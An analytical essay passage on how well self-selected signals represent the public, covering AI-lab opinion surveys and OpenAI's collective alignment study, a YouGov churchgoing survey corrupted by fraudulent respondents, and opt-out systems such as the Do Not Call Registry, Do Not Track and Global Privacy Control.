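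### Where heavy users resemble the public

The Public Record can show what a lab would miss if it surveyed only its users. Among people who used AI daily for work, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all and 64% of the public overall. A survey of daily work users alone would therefore have underestimated public worry about job loss by 10 points. It would have done the same for dependency, which worried 46% of them and 56% of the public.

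On government involvement in AI, heavy users differ little from the public. Anthropic looked separately at the people who used AI at least once a day both for work and in their personal lives, about 6% of Americans. In this group, 74% thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public. Their views on how far the government should go in eight areas, such as privacy and child safety, were also nearly identical to everyone else's.

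These heavy users were younger, more urban and more often male than Americans overall, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. They also trusted AI companies more and were much less inclined to slow or stop AI development. A lab that surveyed only heavy users would get roughly the public's answer on whether the government should have a role, but it would underestimate public support for slowing development.

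In Meng's identity, the correlation between taking part and holding an opinion has to be worked out separately for each question. It is likely to be strong where the opinion helps predict who uses AI. Anthropic suggests that experience with AI may make people less worried about their jobs, because they learn to work with it or discover its limits. Worried people may also avoid AI. In both cases, a survey of users will understate the public's worry about jobs. Views on regulation have less to do with whether someone uses a chatbot, so the same survey may get them about right.

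The 71% should not reassure a lab much, because the question was so broad that people could agree the government should be involved while meaning quite different things. When Anthropic asked how heavily the government should intervene in each of the eight areas, only privacy and child safety had a majority for more than a minimal role. Groups that agree on a vague principle may still disagree about a particular rule, although heavy users and the public mostly did not in this survey.

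Weighting a survey of users might not correct it and could make it less accurate. Worry about job loss rises with education, and Americans with postgraduate degrees were almost 10 points more worried than those who had at most finished high school. Heavy users are more likely than other people to have been to college, so the obvious correction is to give less educated users more weight. If worry rises with education among users too, this would lower the estimate and move it further from the public's 64%. The trait that matters here is AI use, and a survey of only users can't be weighted to represent people who don't use AI.

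These contrasts also measure only the difference between people who use AI a lot and people who don't. The Public Record doesn't show which users would answer a lab's own survey, because YouGov didn't recruit people through a chatbot.

### How OpenAI used people's rankings

In August 2025, OpenAI published a study that asked people how a model should behave, rather than what worries them about AI. The study was meant to test the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should act. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

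OpenAI didn't ask participants to read the Model Spec. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Every prompt came with four possible answers. OpenAI generated three to cover a realistic spread of opinion, and its model GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking and wrote down criteria for a good answer.

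To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and admitting uncertainty. Disagreements were mostly over what a model may say about politics, about sexual or graphic subjects, and in criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

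The 80% is a share of judgements about answers, so it doesn't mean that 80% of people agree with the Model Spec. What counts as a high score also depends on the method. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random choices would agree with people half the time, so 80% would be well above chance but far from unanimity.

A more serious problem is that the ranker may agree with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the model on human preference data and that this probably affected how the model read the Spec. Researchers could test how much by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec, or with a deliberately different one. If agreement barely fell from 80%, most of it would reflect the model's training. OpenAI also says that another model could rank the answers differently, because parts of the Spec leave a lot to interpretation,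 such as the instruction to help with requests from across the political spectrum.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read through the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. A lab can act on a reason like this however few people gave it.

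OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The Model Spec ranks its instructions by authority, and OpenAI says public input is less likely to change the higher-ranking ones. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can. People's preferences therefore had the most influence on how a model behaves when a user hasn't asked for anything different.

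OpenAI's reasons for caution mainly concern effects that participants could not see. A participant might prefer a more permissive answer to a political prompt without considering that someone could use the model to target political messages at millions of people. Someone could rank an erotic answer highly without thinking about children's safety or emotional dependence. OpenAI also had to consider whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. These are good reasons not to turn rankings directly into rules, but they leave the lab as the sole judge of which preferences are too risky to follow, and participants had no chance to answer its objections.

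OpenAI acknowledges most of these limitations, including the small sample, the English requirement, its own choice of prompts and its failure to show the final proposals to participants, who might not have agreed that the proposals reflected what they meant. It adds that people may not see a largely automated process as legitimate. It also released the data, so outside researchers can repeat the comparison with a different ranker.

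In March 2026 OpenAI said that it was still investing in collective alignment and had made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback. The feedback came through forms and published criticism as well as organised exercises like this one. Anybody at OpenAI can propose a change, but a group of staff from across the company approves the final text, so public input remains advisory.

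Anthropic has also asked the public about rules, though on a smaller scale than its interviews. Its training method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles, and in a 2023 experiment members of the American public helped write one. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for attempts to involve the public in Constitutional AI and found only one, which included only US citizens. The 80,508 interviews covered far more of the world but were less closely tied to Claude's behaviour. Anthropic says they inform how it builds Claude, but the next steps it describes are mostly further research, starting with a study of whether Claude improves people's lives over time.

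Both labs would have trouble writing a single rule from what people told them. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data, 49% of people asked for truthfulness, and no more than a quarter asked for any other value. But they meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Some people also asked for guardrails, the limits on what a model will say, while others objected to them. Many distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which people can't express when they can only choose the better of two answers.

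### Testing the yardstick

The comparisons between heavy users and the public depend on the Public Record describing the public accurately. But YouGov's panel is opt-in, so its respondents were volunteers too.

Anthropic reports a margin of sampling error of ±0.6 percentage points for the national results. A simple random sample of 51,993 people would have a margin of about 0.4 points, so the published figure seems to include the extra noise from weighting. But the margin covers only random error. In the Pew comparison with official benchmarks, opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 points, nearly ten times Anthropic's margin.

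The polling profession has argued for years about whether surveys of volunteers should come with such margins. Anthropic doesn't try to provide the tested model of who took part that Baker and colleagues require. It lists the traits that YouGov used for quotas and weights, but doesn't argue that panel members resemble other Americans with the same traits. The only limitation it gives in its account of the method is that the results describe opinion in late 2025. A reader who sees "±0.6" is likely to take it as the total error.

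That doesn't make the main findings doubtful. An error of 6 points would leave job worry between 58% and 70%, and the 16-point difference between daily work users and non-users is too large to dismiss. But an error of 6 points could account for the 3-point difference on government involvement, so it is safer to say that heavy users and the public have similar views on regulation than that heavy users are keener on it.

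### The churchgoing survey that YouGov got wrong

A quota sample can also be much less accurate than the average suggests. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report on churchgoing in England and Wales. It compared YouGov surveys of 19,000 adults in 2018 and 13,000 in 2024. The share of adults who went to church at least once a month had apparently risen from 8% to 12%. Among people aged 18 to 24, the apparent rise was from 4% to 16%, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival*.

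Surveys that select people at random found no such revival. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* used the British Social Attitudes survey, which starts from randomly selected postal addresses. In that survey, the share of adults who were Christian and went to church at least monthly fell from 12% in 2018 to 9% in 2024, and from 8% to 6% among those under 35. YouGov's own polls also conflicted. Humanists UK's *Religious revival claims fatally undermined by contradictory data*, from a group that campaigns for non-religious people, points out that the larger British Election Study, which YouGov also conducted, asked the same question at around the same time and recorded about half as much churchgoing. The samples were too large for chance to explain the difference.

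YouGov checked its data when the report first attracted attention and found no problem. After the criticism continued, it checked again with better tools, and in March 2026 it announced that some respondents were fraudulent. YouGov had not properly applied some of the anti-fraud measures it had in 2024, so enough fraudulent respondents got through to change the main result by a few points. The Bible Society withdrew the report on 26 March. Church Times quotes the Society as calling the sample "faulty", and Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* adds that the Society had repeatedly asked YouGov whether the results were reliable and had been assured that they were.

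The sociologist David Voas thought the Society shared the blame. He told a briefing covered by Religion News Service that experts had warned it about bogus respondents for most of a year, and that it had refused to let other researchers examine the data.

The main error was in the trend. If the random-sample survey is right, YouGov's figure for all adults was about 4 points too low in 2018 and 3 points too high in 2024. Either error alone would be normal for an opt-in sample, but together they made a fall of 3 points look like a rise of 4. The comparison is approximate because the two surveys cover slightly different areas and define churchgoers slightly differently. Anthropic intends to repeat the Public Record regularly to track changes in opinion. If the quality of the panel improves or declines between rounds, opinion will appear to have changed when it has not.

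YouGov and the Bible Society agreed to repeat the survey, with fieldwork due by early summer 2026. In Psephizo's *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?*, the Society's chief executive, Paul Williams, said that the new survey would use the same method, this time with the safeguards switched on, and that an updated report would follow later in the year. The Society still maintained that a revival was under way, citing rising Bible sales among other evidence. *No revival in sight*, from NatCen, which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, reports that 4% of adults under 35 attended a Christian service weekly in 2025, compared with 5% in 2018.

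Random samples can also give unreliable results for small groups. NatCen's figure for weekly attendance among followers of non-Christian religions fell from 39% in 2024 to 23% in 2025. Those percentages came from only 206 and 254 people, and NatCen warns that chance affects results for small groups more. An opt-in panel can supply thousands of people from a small group at much lower cost, which is a large part of its appeal to people who want results for groups such as young people from ethnic minorities.

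### Bogus respondents and AI-generated answers

YouGov had trouble with its sample of young people from ethnic minorities. It had set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity, some of which had few genuine panel members. Fraudsters claim to belong to scarce groups because they expect more survey invitations and therefore more rewards. The quotas were meant to make the sample more representative, but they gave fraudsters a larger share of it.

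The damage they do depends on how common the true answer is. Let *b* be the share of respondents who are bogus, *p* the share of genuine respondents who would say yes, and *y* the share of bogus respondents who say yes. The survey will report

*p* × (1 − *b*) + *y* × *b*.

Suppose 4% of genuine respondents go to church every month. If 5% of all respondents are bogus and all of them say they go, the survey will report 8.8%, more than double the true figure. The effect is small for a common opinion. If 5% of the people in the Public Record were bogus, the true figure for job worries, reported as 64%, would be between 62% and 67%, however the bogus respondents had answered.

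By the same arithmetic, if monthly churchgoing among young adults had really stayed at 4%, about one young respondent in eight would have to be bogus to produce YouGov's 16%, even if every bogus respondent claimed to be a churchgoer. Pew Research Center has found something similar elsewhere. In one study, 12% of young adults in an opt-in survey said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 1% of respondents aged 65 and over. Pew also found that young respondents in opt-in surveys are far more likely to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the truth. A widely reported poll appeared to show high levels of Holocaust denial among young Americans, but Pew did not find the same result when it put the question to a random sample.

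An AI lab should therefore be most suspicious of opt-in results about rare opinions and unusual behaviour, such as romantic attachment to a chatbot. The Public Record's results for heavy users may be unreliable for the same reason. This group had 2,717 people and was younger than average. If 1% of all respondents, or about 520 people, were bogus and claimed to use AI every day for everything, they would make up nearly a fifth of the group. The finding about regulation would probably still hold, because even if all of them had also supported government involvement, support among the genuine heavy users would be about 68%, close to the national figure.

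There is no evidence that this happened. YouGov says that fewer than 1% of its British panel now fail its fraud tests, but that figure doesn't cover its American panel at the end of 2025. Genuine respondents seem to have been hard to find in some places. In Alaska, for example, YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people and got 232.

Until recently, most bogus respondents were people rushing through a survey or running many accounts at once. Careless answers show signs such as contradictions and implausible speed, which language models can avoid. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that it is easy to program a language model to answer opt-in surveys as many different invented people and get past survey companies' fraud checks. Pew reports that Westwood calls this an "existential threat" to the validity of such surveys.

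People have long faked survey answers for money without caring what the survey finds, but those who fake signatures or comments to a regulator usually want a particular result. A program that can convincingly pose as a 19-year-old from Ohio could serve either purpose, and a campaign that wanted to influence a poll about AI could tell it what to answer. The quotas would not stop it, because it would claim to belong to whichever group the survey still needed.

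Random selection gives some protection against fake respondents, because nobody can volunteer for a survey that starts from a list of addresses. A lab that surveys its own users can instead check how long an account has existed, whether anyone has paid for it and how it has been used over the past year. These details are harder to fake than a date of birth, so they can help establish that a real user gave the answer.

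## The US National Do Not Call Registry

Unlike a survey of volunteers, the National Do Not Call Registry is useful even if the people who take part differ from those who don't. It lists American phone numbers whose owners don't want sales calls, and companies that sell by phone must not call them, with some exceptions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, runs the registry and counted 258,515,050 numbers on it at the end of September 2025, according to *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025).

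### From sign-up to fine

The FTC opened the registry on 27 June 2003, after a three-year review in which it considered more than 64,000 public comments, most of them in favour. Anyone can register a home or mobile number for free, either online or by calling a toll-free line from that phone. People who register online must click a link in a confirmation email within 72 hours, according to Disability Navigator's *End Telemarketing*. The phone call is the better check that the number belongs to the person registering it, because the email shows only that somebody has a working email address.

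In its guidance, the FTC tells companies to compare their calling lists with the registry at least every 31 days. The companies receive only phone numbers, sorted by area code. They must renew their subscriptions every year and get the first five area codes free, according to *FTC Announces Increased Telemarketer Fees* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). Since October 2026, each additional area code has cost $85 and access to the whole country has cost $23,425 (Rijo, 2026, *Telemarketers face $85 per area code*).

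Charities, political organisations and survey researchers may still call a registered number. A company may also call if it has done business with the number's owner in the past 18 months, has received an inquiry from them in the past three months, or has their written permission. Past customers can end a company's exemption by telling it to stop calling.

The FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and state officials all enforce the rules, and violators can be fined up to $53,088. By contrast, companies were free to ignore signals such as the Do Not Track setting in web browsers and many opt-outs from AI training.

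The list grew quickly. Goh, Hui and Png (2008), in *Social Interaction, Observational Learning, and Privacy*, quote a newspaper report that more than 10 million numbers were registered in the first four days. Salon's *The day the dinnertime phone calls stopped* (2003) put the total above 23 million by mid-July. It reached 57.8 million in February 2004, according to the FTC, and more than 145 million by October 2007. The FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2011) gives a total of over 209 million. Growth has since slowed, with a net gain of about 4.8 million in the year to September 2025.

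These are counts of phone numbers, and one person can register several. New Hampshire has 95,852 registered numbers for every 100,000 residents, children included. Disconnected numbers stay on the list until a phone company reassigns them. Registrations originally expired after five years, but by 2008 the FTC had promised to stop dropping them. The total therefore includes registrations that people have long forgotten, and it would hardly fall even if Americans stopped objecting to sales calls.

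### Who signed up

The people who registered in the first year were not a cross-section of the country. For *Who Signed Up for the Do-Not-Call List?*, Varian, Wallenberg and Woroch (2004) obtained the registered numbers from the FTC, with details removed for privacy. According to *Economics of the Information Economy*, NBER's summary of the conference where they presented the work, they assigned more than 60 million numbers to counties and matched them with household data from the 2000 census. They then estimated how the odds of signing up varied with county characteristics.

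Sign-up was higher in places with higher incomes and more education. It was lower in places with more Latino residents and more households where nobody over a certain age speaks English very well, which the census calls "linguistic isolation". Internet access seemed to make no difference. People signed up less where their state had its own list, unless the state had merged it with the national one.

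The income finding is the best supported. Goh and colleagues also found more registrations in richer counties, but education made no significant difference in their data, and they say a later version of the Varian paper found that education reduced sign-up. County averages can also mislead about individuals. Counties with many Latino residents could have fewer registrations even if Latino residents register as often as their neighbours.

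A poll from the registry's first four days avoids that last problem because its respondents were individuals. The research firm WirthlinWorldwide questioned 1,000 adults, a sample that MediaPost's *Don't Call the Elderly, the Wealthy* describes as representative. Chief Marketer's *Older and Wealthier Consumers Most Likely to Sign Up for DNC List* reports that half said they would sign up, rising to 56% of people aged 55 and over and 63% of those with household incomes above $60,000. Adults under 25 were the least likely to say so. Some of the people who said they would sign up surely never did.

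As a sample of American opinion, then, the registry has the same kind of fault as the vaccine survey on Facebook. As a list of instructions it has no fault at all. A telemarketer needs to know whether a particular number is on the list, and no fact about the other 258 million entries changes the answer. If every person on the list were a rich pensioner, each of them would still be entitled to a quiet phone. (An entry for a shared landline does cover the rest of the household, who may not have agreed to it.)

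Skew matters in a different way here, because people who want to register may not know how. In February 2008 Congress passed a law requiring the FTC to report on how well it was reaching older people and immigrant communities, which led to the *Additional Report to Congress* (2009). The remedy is to help more of them sign up. Reweighting, the usual remedy for a skewed survey, wouldn't work because giving some registrations more weight wouldn't stop calls to people who haven't registered.

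### How individual choice saved the registry in court

Telemarketers sued before the registry took effect. On 23 September 2003 a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that the FTC had no authority to run it, and two days later a judge in Colorado ruled that it violated the constitutional right to free speech. Congress quickly passed a law confirming the FTC's authority. In February 2004 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the free-speech challenge and upheld the registry in *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

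American courts protect advertising less strongly than political speech, but the government still has to justify restricting it. The government must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance that interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Here the government's interests were privacy at home and protection from fraud, and nobody disputed that both were substantial.

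The telemarketers' main argument was that the registry did too little to protect privacy, because charities and politicians could still call the numbers on it. The court replied that a rule can address part of a problem if the part is large enough. By the industry's own estimate, an average consumer got 2.64 sales calls a week, or about 137 a year, which came to 6.85 billion calls a year for the 50 million numbers then on the list. The registry would not stop all of them, but telemarketers had told the FTC that they might lay off up to half of their staff, which suggested that it would stop many.

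The size of the list mattered to this part of the ruling because the court used it to estimate how many calls the registry would block. A list with a few hundred entries would have made a weaker case. The court did not use the list's size to show that most Americans supported the rule.

The Tenth Circuit held that the registry did not restrict too much speech, because individuals choose whether to join it. The court relied on *Rowan*, a 1970 Supreme Court case about a law that let householders stop a company from sending them mail they considered sexually provocative. The Supreme Court upheld that law because it "permits a citizen to erect a wall" and leaves the decision to the citizen. In 1943 it had struck down a city's ban on door-to-door canvassing, partly because householders could decide for themselves whom to turn away. The Tenth Circuit found the registry closer to the law in *Rowan*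 than to the canvassing ban, since it blocks calls only to people who have said they don't want them and companies can still reach willing listeners.

The telemarketers proposed an older system as a less restrictive alternative. Since the 1990s, each company had kept its own list of people who had asked it not to call. The court agreed with the FTC that this system had failed. Every company could call each household once before being asked to stop, people had to repeat the request to each new caller, and many companies ignored it. Nobody could check whether a company had removed their number.

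The court decided only whether a government may offer people this choice, and it expressed no opinion on whether the registry could lawfully cover charities and politicians. Its reasoning is still useful to a lab deciding between a setting each user controls and a rule for everybody. If some users don't want a chatbot to discuss diets with them, a setting gives them what they asked for without changing the chatbot for anyone else. To justify banning the subject, the lab would need evidence about the other users, which a list of people who object can't provide.

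### What the total says about everyone else

The registry is still some evidence of public opinion because so many people are on it. Farbman (2005), in *Has the Do Not Call Registry Turned Out To Be a Survey…*, gives an estimate that about 45% of all landline numbers were registered by the middle of 2005. If those entries were genuine, the share of landlines whose owners wanted fewer sales calls was between 45% and 100%. That range is wide, but the imaginary AI petition, with 100,000 signers among a billion users, set a minimum of only 0.01%. A minimum of 45% makes it hard to argue that only a small fringe objected to telemarketing.

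The registry is much weaker evidence of how strongly registrants objected to the calls. Registration is free and takes a few minutes, so mild irritation is enough reason to sign up. Before 2003, some states charged a fee to join their own lists, and Goh and colleagues reason that households on those lists probably valued privacy more than people who joined the free national one.

Some people may also have joined because others did. *Newspaper Reports and Consumer Choice* found that news reports about the registry increased registrations, and that reports mentioning how many people had already signed up increased them more. The effect of coverage was small, though. A 1% increase in the number of reports raised registrations by 0.018%, so doubling the coverage would have raised them by little more than 1%.

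Goh and colleagues asked whether people rushed to register because they wanted privacy or because they were copying one another. They studied landline registrations in 381 counties over the first nine weeks, and modelled how each week's registrations related to income, household size, how often people saw friends and neighbours, newspaper coverage, and the share of households already registered. They suspected that as some households registered, telemarketers would call the remaining ones more often and so push them to register too. To test this, they checked whether earlier registrations led to more new ones in states with heavier telemarketing. They found that this diversion of calls mattered more than learning from other people's choices, and concluded that Americans strongly wanted to avoid the calls.

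The timing makes that conclusion less certain. Telemarketers had no legal duty to stop calling numbers registered before September 2003 until 1 October, after the nine weeks covered by the study. The apparent diversion could instead reflect people expecting more calls, or some other difference between states with heavy and light telemarketing. *Privacy and Marketing Externalities* is more convincing because it used the date when enforcement began. It found that a 1% increase in first-wave registrations was associated with a 3.1% increase in later ones.

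If that is right, signing up for the registry can affect people who haven't signed up, even though it gives no instruction on their behalf. It would also mean that many people who weren't on the list in the summer of 2003 joined later because the calls had got worse, so their absence that summer didn't show that they would tolerate worse calls.

The appeals court said that people who want sales calls will not register. That is nearly always true, but not registering doesn't show that someone wants the calls. Some people don't know about the list, some have trouble with English, and some get few calls. There is some evidence for the last reason in a survey by the Customer Care Alliance, which the FTC cited as proof of the registry's success. People on the list reported an average of 6 calls a month, 80% fewer than before they joined, which implies that they used to get about 30. People off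 the list were getting 22. The figures rely on people's memories, and 22 a month is about twice the industry's own estimate from before the registry. Still, they suggest that the registry attracted the people who got the most calls, and that some of the others may have had less to complain about.

Complaints to the FTC can't fill the gap either. The agency checks that a person's number is on the registry before accepting a complaint about a live caller, so those figures leave out anyone who hates sales calls but has never registered.

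Organ donation provides the best-known evidence that people who don't sign up for something may still want it. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries and found that nearly everyone counted as a potential donor where the law presumed consent, but only a minority did where people had to sign up. Neighbouring countries are unlikely to disagree that much about donation. In an online experiment that Johnson and Goldstein also ran, people who had to choose without a default agreed to donate about as often as those who had to opt out, and far more often than those who had to opt in. The opt-in rule therefore missed many people who were willing to donate. Similarly, many people who haven't joined the Do Not Call Registry might choose to stop telemarketing calls if they had to decide either way.

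Later studies of actual donations found a weaker and less consistent difference between the two systems. One reason is that hospitals in many countries with presumed consent still ask the family. This limits what changing the default can achieve, but it supports the point about silence, since doctors who consult relatives are not treating silence as a firm decision. The comparison with phone calls is also limited, because signing up as a donor means thinking about one's own death, and reluctance to do that is unlikely to keep people off a list that stops sales calls.

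### The calls that kept coming

*Telemarketing* (2005), by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the registry's objective as limiting unwanted telemarketing calls to registered people. The registry did well by that standard at first. In the Customer Care Alliance survey, 87% of people who had signed up said they got fewer calls.

The registry could do much less about callers who were already breaking the law. Sales calls that play a recorded message, known as robocalls, are illegal without the person's written permission, whether or not the number is on the registry. A fraudster who ignores that rule has no reason to buy the list and check it. The FTC says that if a registered number still gets a lot of unwanted calls, they are probably from scammers.

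Americans receive billions of robocalls. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*, reports that scam robocalls and texts cost Americans $2 billion in 2025. YouMail, which sells protection against robocalls, estimates the monthly total in *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026).

The FTC's figures for registrations and complaints show how little enrolment reveals about performance.

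| Year to September | Numbers on the registry | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 244.3 million | 5.0 million |
| 2022 | 246.8 million | 3.1 million |
| 2023 | 249.5 million | 2.1 million |
| 2024 | 253.7 million | 2.1 million |
| 2025 | 258.5 million | 2.6 million |

The registry grew every year, while complaints fell by more than half and then rose again. The FTC (2005) recorded only 548,230 complaints in 2004, when the list was far smaller. There is no simple pattern among the states either. Arizona had the most complaints per person in 2025 but ranked 40th for registrations, while New Hampshire ranked first for registrations and 19th for complaints. A high number of registrations could even be a bad sign, if people are joining because the calls are getting worse.

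Complaints are a better guide than enrolment, but they too come from people who chose to send them. The 1.6 million robocall complaints in 2025 amount to roughly one for every 18,000 scam calls and texts. The FTC warns in its data book that the complaints are unverified and do not come from a consumer survey. When it announced the figures, however, it described a fall of about 48% in complaints since 2021 as a fall in "unwanted calls". Calls may have fallen by as much, or people may have grown tired of reporting them.

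The measures that seem to work against robocalls target the companies that give illegal callers access to the phone network, and don't involve the list. According to The Independent, the FTC partly attributes the fall in robocall complaints since 2017 to its pursuit of internet phone companies that carry illegal calls. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers. Both measures can protect people who never registered.

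An AI lab that lets users opt out of training could likewise report that millions had done so, which would show that many people wanted the option. To find out whether the opt-out worked, an auditor would have to search the training data for conversations from those users' accounts.

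## Do Not Track and opt-outs from AI training

Do Not Track was a browser setting for people who didn't want advertising companies to follow them from one website to the next. It was named after the Do Not Call Registry but had no comparable law behind it. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, every major browser adopted the idea after it was proposed in 2009. It changed very little, because websites were free to ignore it.

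### How the signal worked

When a user turned on Do Not Track, their browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request for a page, picture or advertisement. "DNT: 0" meant that the user was willing to accept tracking. If the user had expressed no preference, the browser sent neither. The company that received the request could choose whether to stop collecting data.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a group to work on the Do Not Track signal in September 2011. The final text, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), sets detailed rules for what a browser may send but does not require the recipient to stop tracking. A site could reply with a code showing whether it tracked the user, and could name whichever set of rules it claimed to follow.

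The group defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts, such as unrelated websites, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. A newspaper could therefore record what its readers looked at on its own site without tracking them. But the members could not agree on what a company had to do when it received the signal. A draft on compliance had few adopters, and a W3C plan for the group's later work ruled out specifying how websites should respect a preference.

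By then both sides had lost patience. Jonathan Mayer, one of the signal's original proposers, quit the group in July 2013 because he saw no realistic prospect of agreement. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising and media trade associations, left two months later, according to AdExchanger's *Ad industry consortium quits Do Not Track group*. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because it found that too few sites used the signal and saw no sign that more planned to.

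### Whether a default can express a choice

The best-known dispute over Do Not Track began on 31 May 2012, when Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn it on by default. The Digital Advertising Alliance (2012) objected the same day, although Microsoft was a member. Its officials said that members had agreed at a White House event that February to honour the signal only if browsers did not make it the default (eWeek, *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*). In October the alliance told companies that they could ignore a signal set by default, saying that it "does not represent user choice; it represents browser-manufacturer choice" (Next TV, *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track*).

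The alliance was right that the signal is good evidence of what users want only if they choose it themselves. Suppose one user in ten would turn the setting on without prompting. If it is off by default, nearly every "DNT: 1" comes from someone who objects to tracking. If it is on by default and hardly anyone changes it, nearly everyone sends the signal, and a website can't tell which users are the one in ten. The W3C text likewise requires general-purpose browsers to start with no preference set, and it forbids internet providers to add the signal for their customers.

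But the argument applies equally to the advertisers' own default, because a person who never opens the settings menu hasn't chosen tracking either. According to Next TV, Microsoft's chief privacy officer, Brendon Lynch, said the company hoped people would make a conscious choice to share their data, which puts the burden of getting consent on the companies that want the data. The advertisers treated an unchanged setting as consent, though, as with organ donation, it is weak evidence of either consent or refusal.

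The W3C's Do Not Track text allowed a browser to ask users whether they wanted to be tracked when they first started it. If browsers had done this, every signal would have reflected a deliberate choice.

Microsoft's default also can't explain why Do Not Track failed. After Microsoft dropped the default in 2015, most advertisers went on ignoring the signal, even from browsers whose users had always had to switch it on themselves. Microsoft had given companies a good argument for disregarding the signal from its own browser, but they could also ignore it from other browsers because nobody could penalise them.

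The dispute continues over newer signals, since some American states require an opt-out to reflect the user's own choice and don't allow preinstalled software to send one by default. Zimmeck (2026), in *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings*, argues that whether a default opt-out is valid should depend on what people expect of the software. A company that markets a browser as private and leaves the opt-out off may be deceiving its customers. W3C had conceded something similar when it gave the example that using a browser called "SuperDoNotTrack" might express a preference and using "SuperFred" would not. The argument is persuasive for people who pick a browser because it promises privacy, but less so for a browser that came with the computer, as Internet Explorer did, because the buyer may have had no expectations about tracking.

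### What legal force changed

Global Privacy Control, which Zimmeck helped to propose, works almost the same way as Do Not Track, with the browser adding the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests. The difference is that businesses covered by California's privacy law must treat this signal as a use of Californians' legal right to stop the sale or sharing of their personal information. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle a case that, according to *SoK*, established that ignoring the signal breaks the law. By November 2025 businesses also had to respect the signal in Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey, as *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) notes.

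The law also gave the signal an agreed meaning, which Do Not Track lacked. A business that receives the signal may not sell or share the user's data, but it may still pass the data to a contractor that works only on its behalf. On 4 December 2026 the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), proposed rules that would name Global Privacy Control and require businesses to honour a signal before they load tracking technology used for sale or sharing.

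Compliance is far better than it was for Do Not Track, but still poor. Researchers at Wesleyan University found that 45% of the websites they examined respected the opt-out in April 2024, according to Reflectiz's *Over Half of Websites Don't Respect User Privacy*. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) studied what happens after a site receives an opt-out. In late 2025, they used automated browsing from Californian internet addresses to visit each of 7,896 popular sites four times. They made one visit without opting out and used a different opt-out method for each of the others, namely Global Privacy Control, the site's own consent banner, and consent codes they inserted in the advertising industry's standard format.

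Each of the three ways of opting out reduced the loading of advertising material, including tracking pixels, only slightly, if at all. One reason is that a site can record a refusal and fail to pass it on. In the study, 82.7% of advertisers never received a consent code from any site. This does little to excuse advertisers in the case of Global Privacy Control, because the browser sends them that signal directly with each request.

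Loading a tracking pixel does not prove an illegal sale, since the law exempts smaller businesses and some contractors. Aziz and Wilson reduced this problem by counting only companies that websites publicly list as authorised to sell their advertising space. The company webXray found similar results in an audit of more than 7,000 sites, PYMNTS reports, but it sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations and so benefits from finding many.

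Enforcement seems to matter at least as much as the wording of the law. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a study in which researchers visited the same sites from ten countries. Visitors from the European Union encountered about half as many trackers as other visitors, and most of the reduction was in places where regulators bring cases.

### California's deletion platform

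A browser signal can't reach data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. On 1 January 2026, California opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which lets a Californian send one request to every registered broker. Since 1 August, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days and act on them, or face a fine of $200 per request per day, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A new law will shorten that cycle to 30 days.

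Enrolment has grown quickly. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reported more than 300,000 people in early June, and the Office of Governor Newsom's *California takes historic action against data brokers* (2026) reported more than 475,000 in August. Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026) reports that the total had passed 600,000 by 24 November. That is about 1.5% of the state's population, which would be a poor result for a petition, but the low share does not weaken any one person's request.

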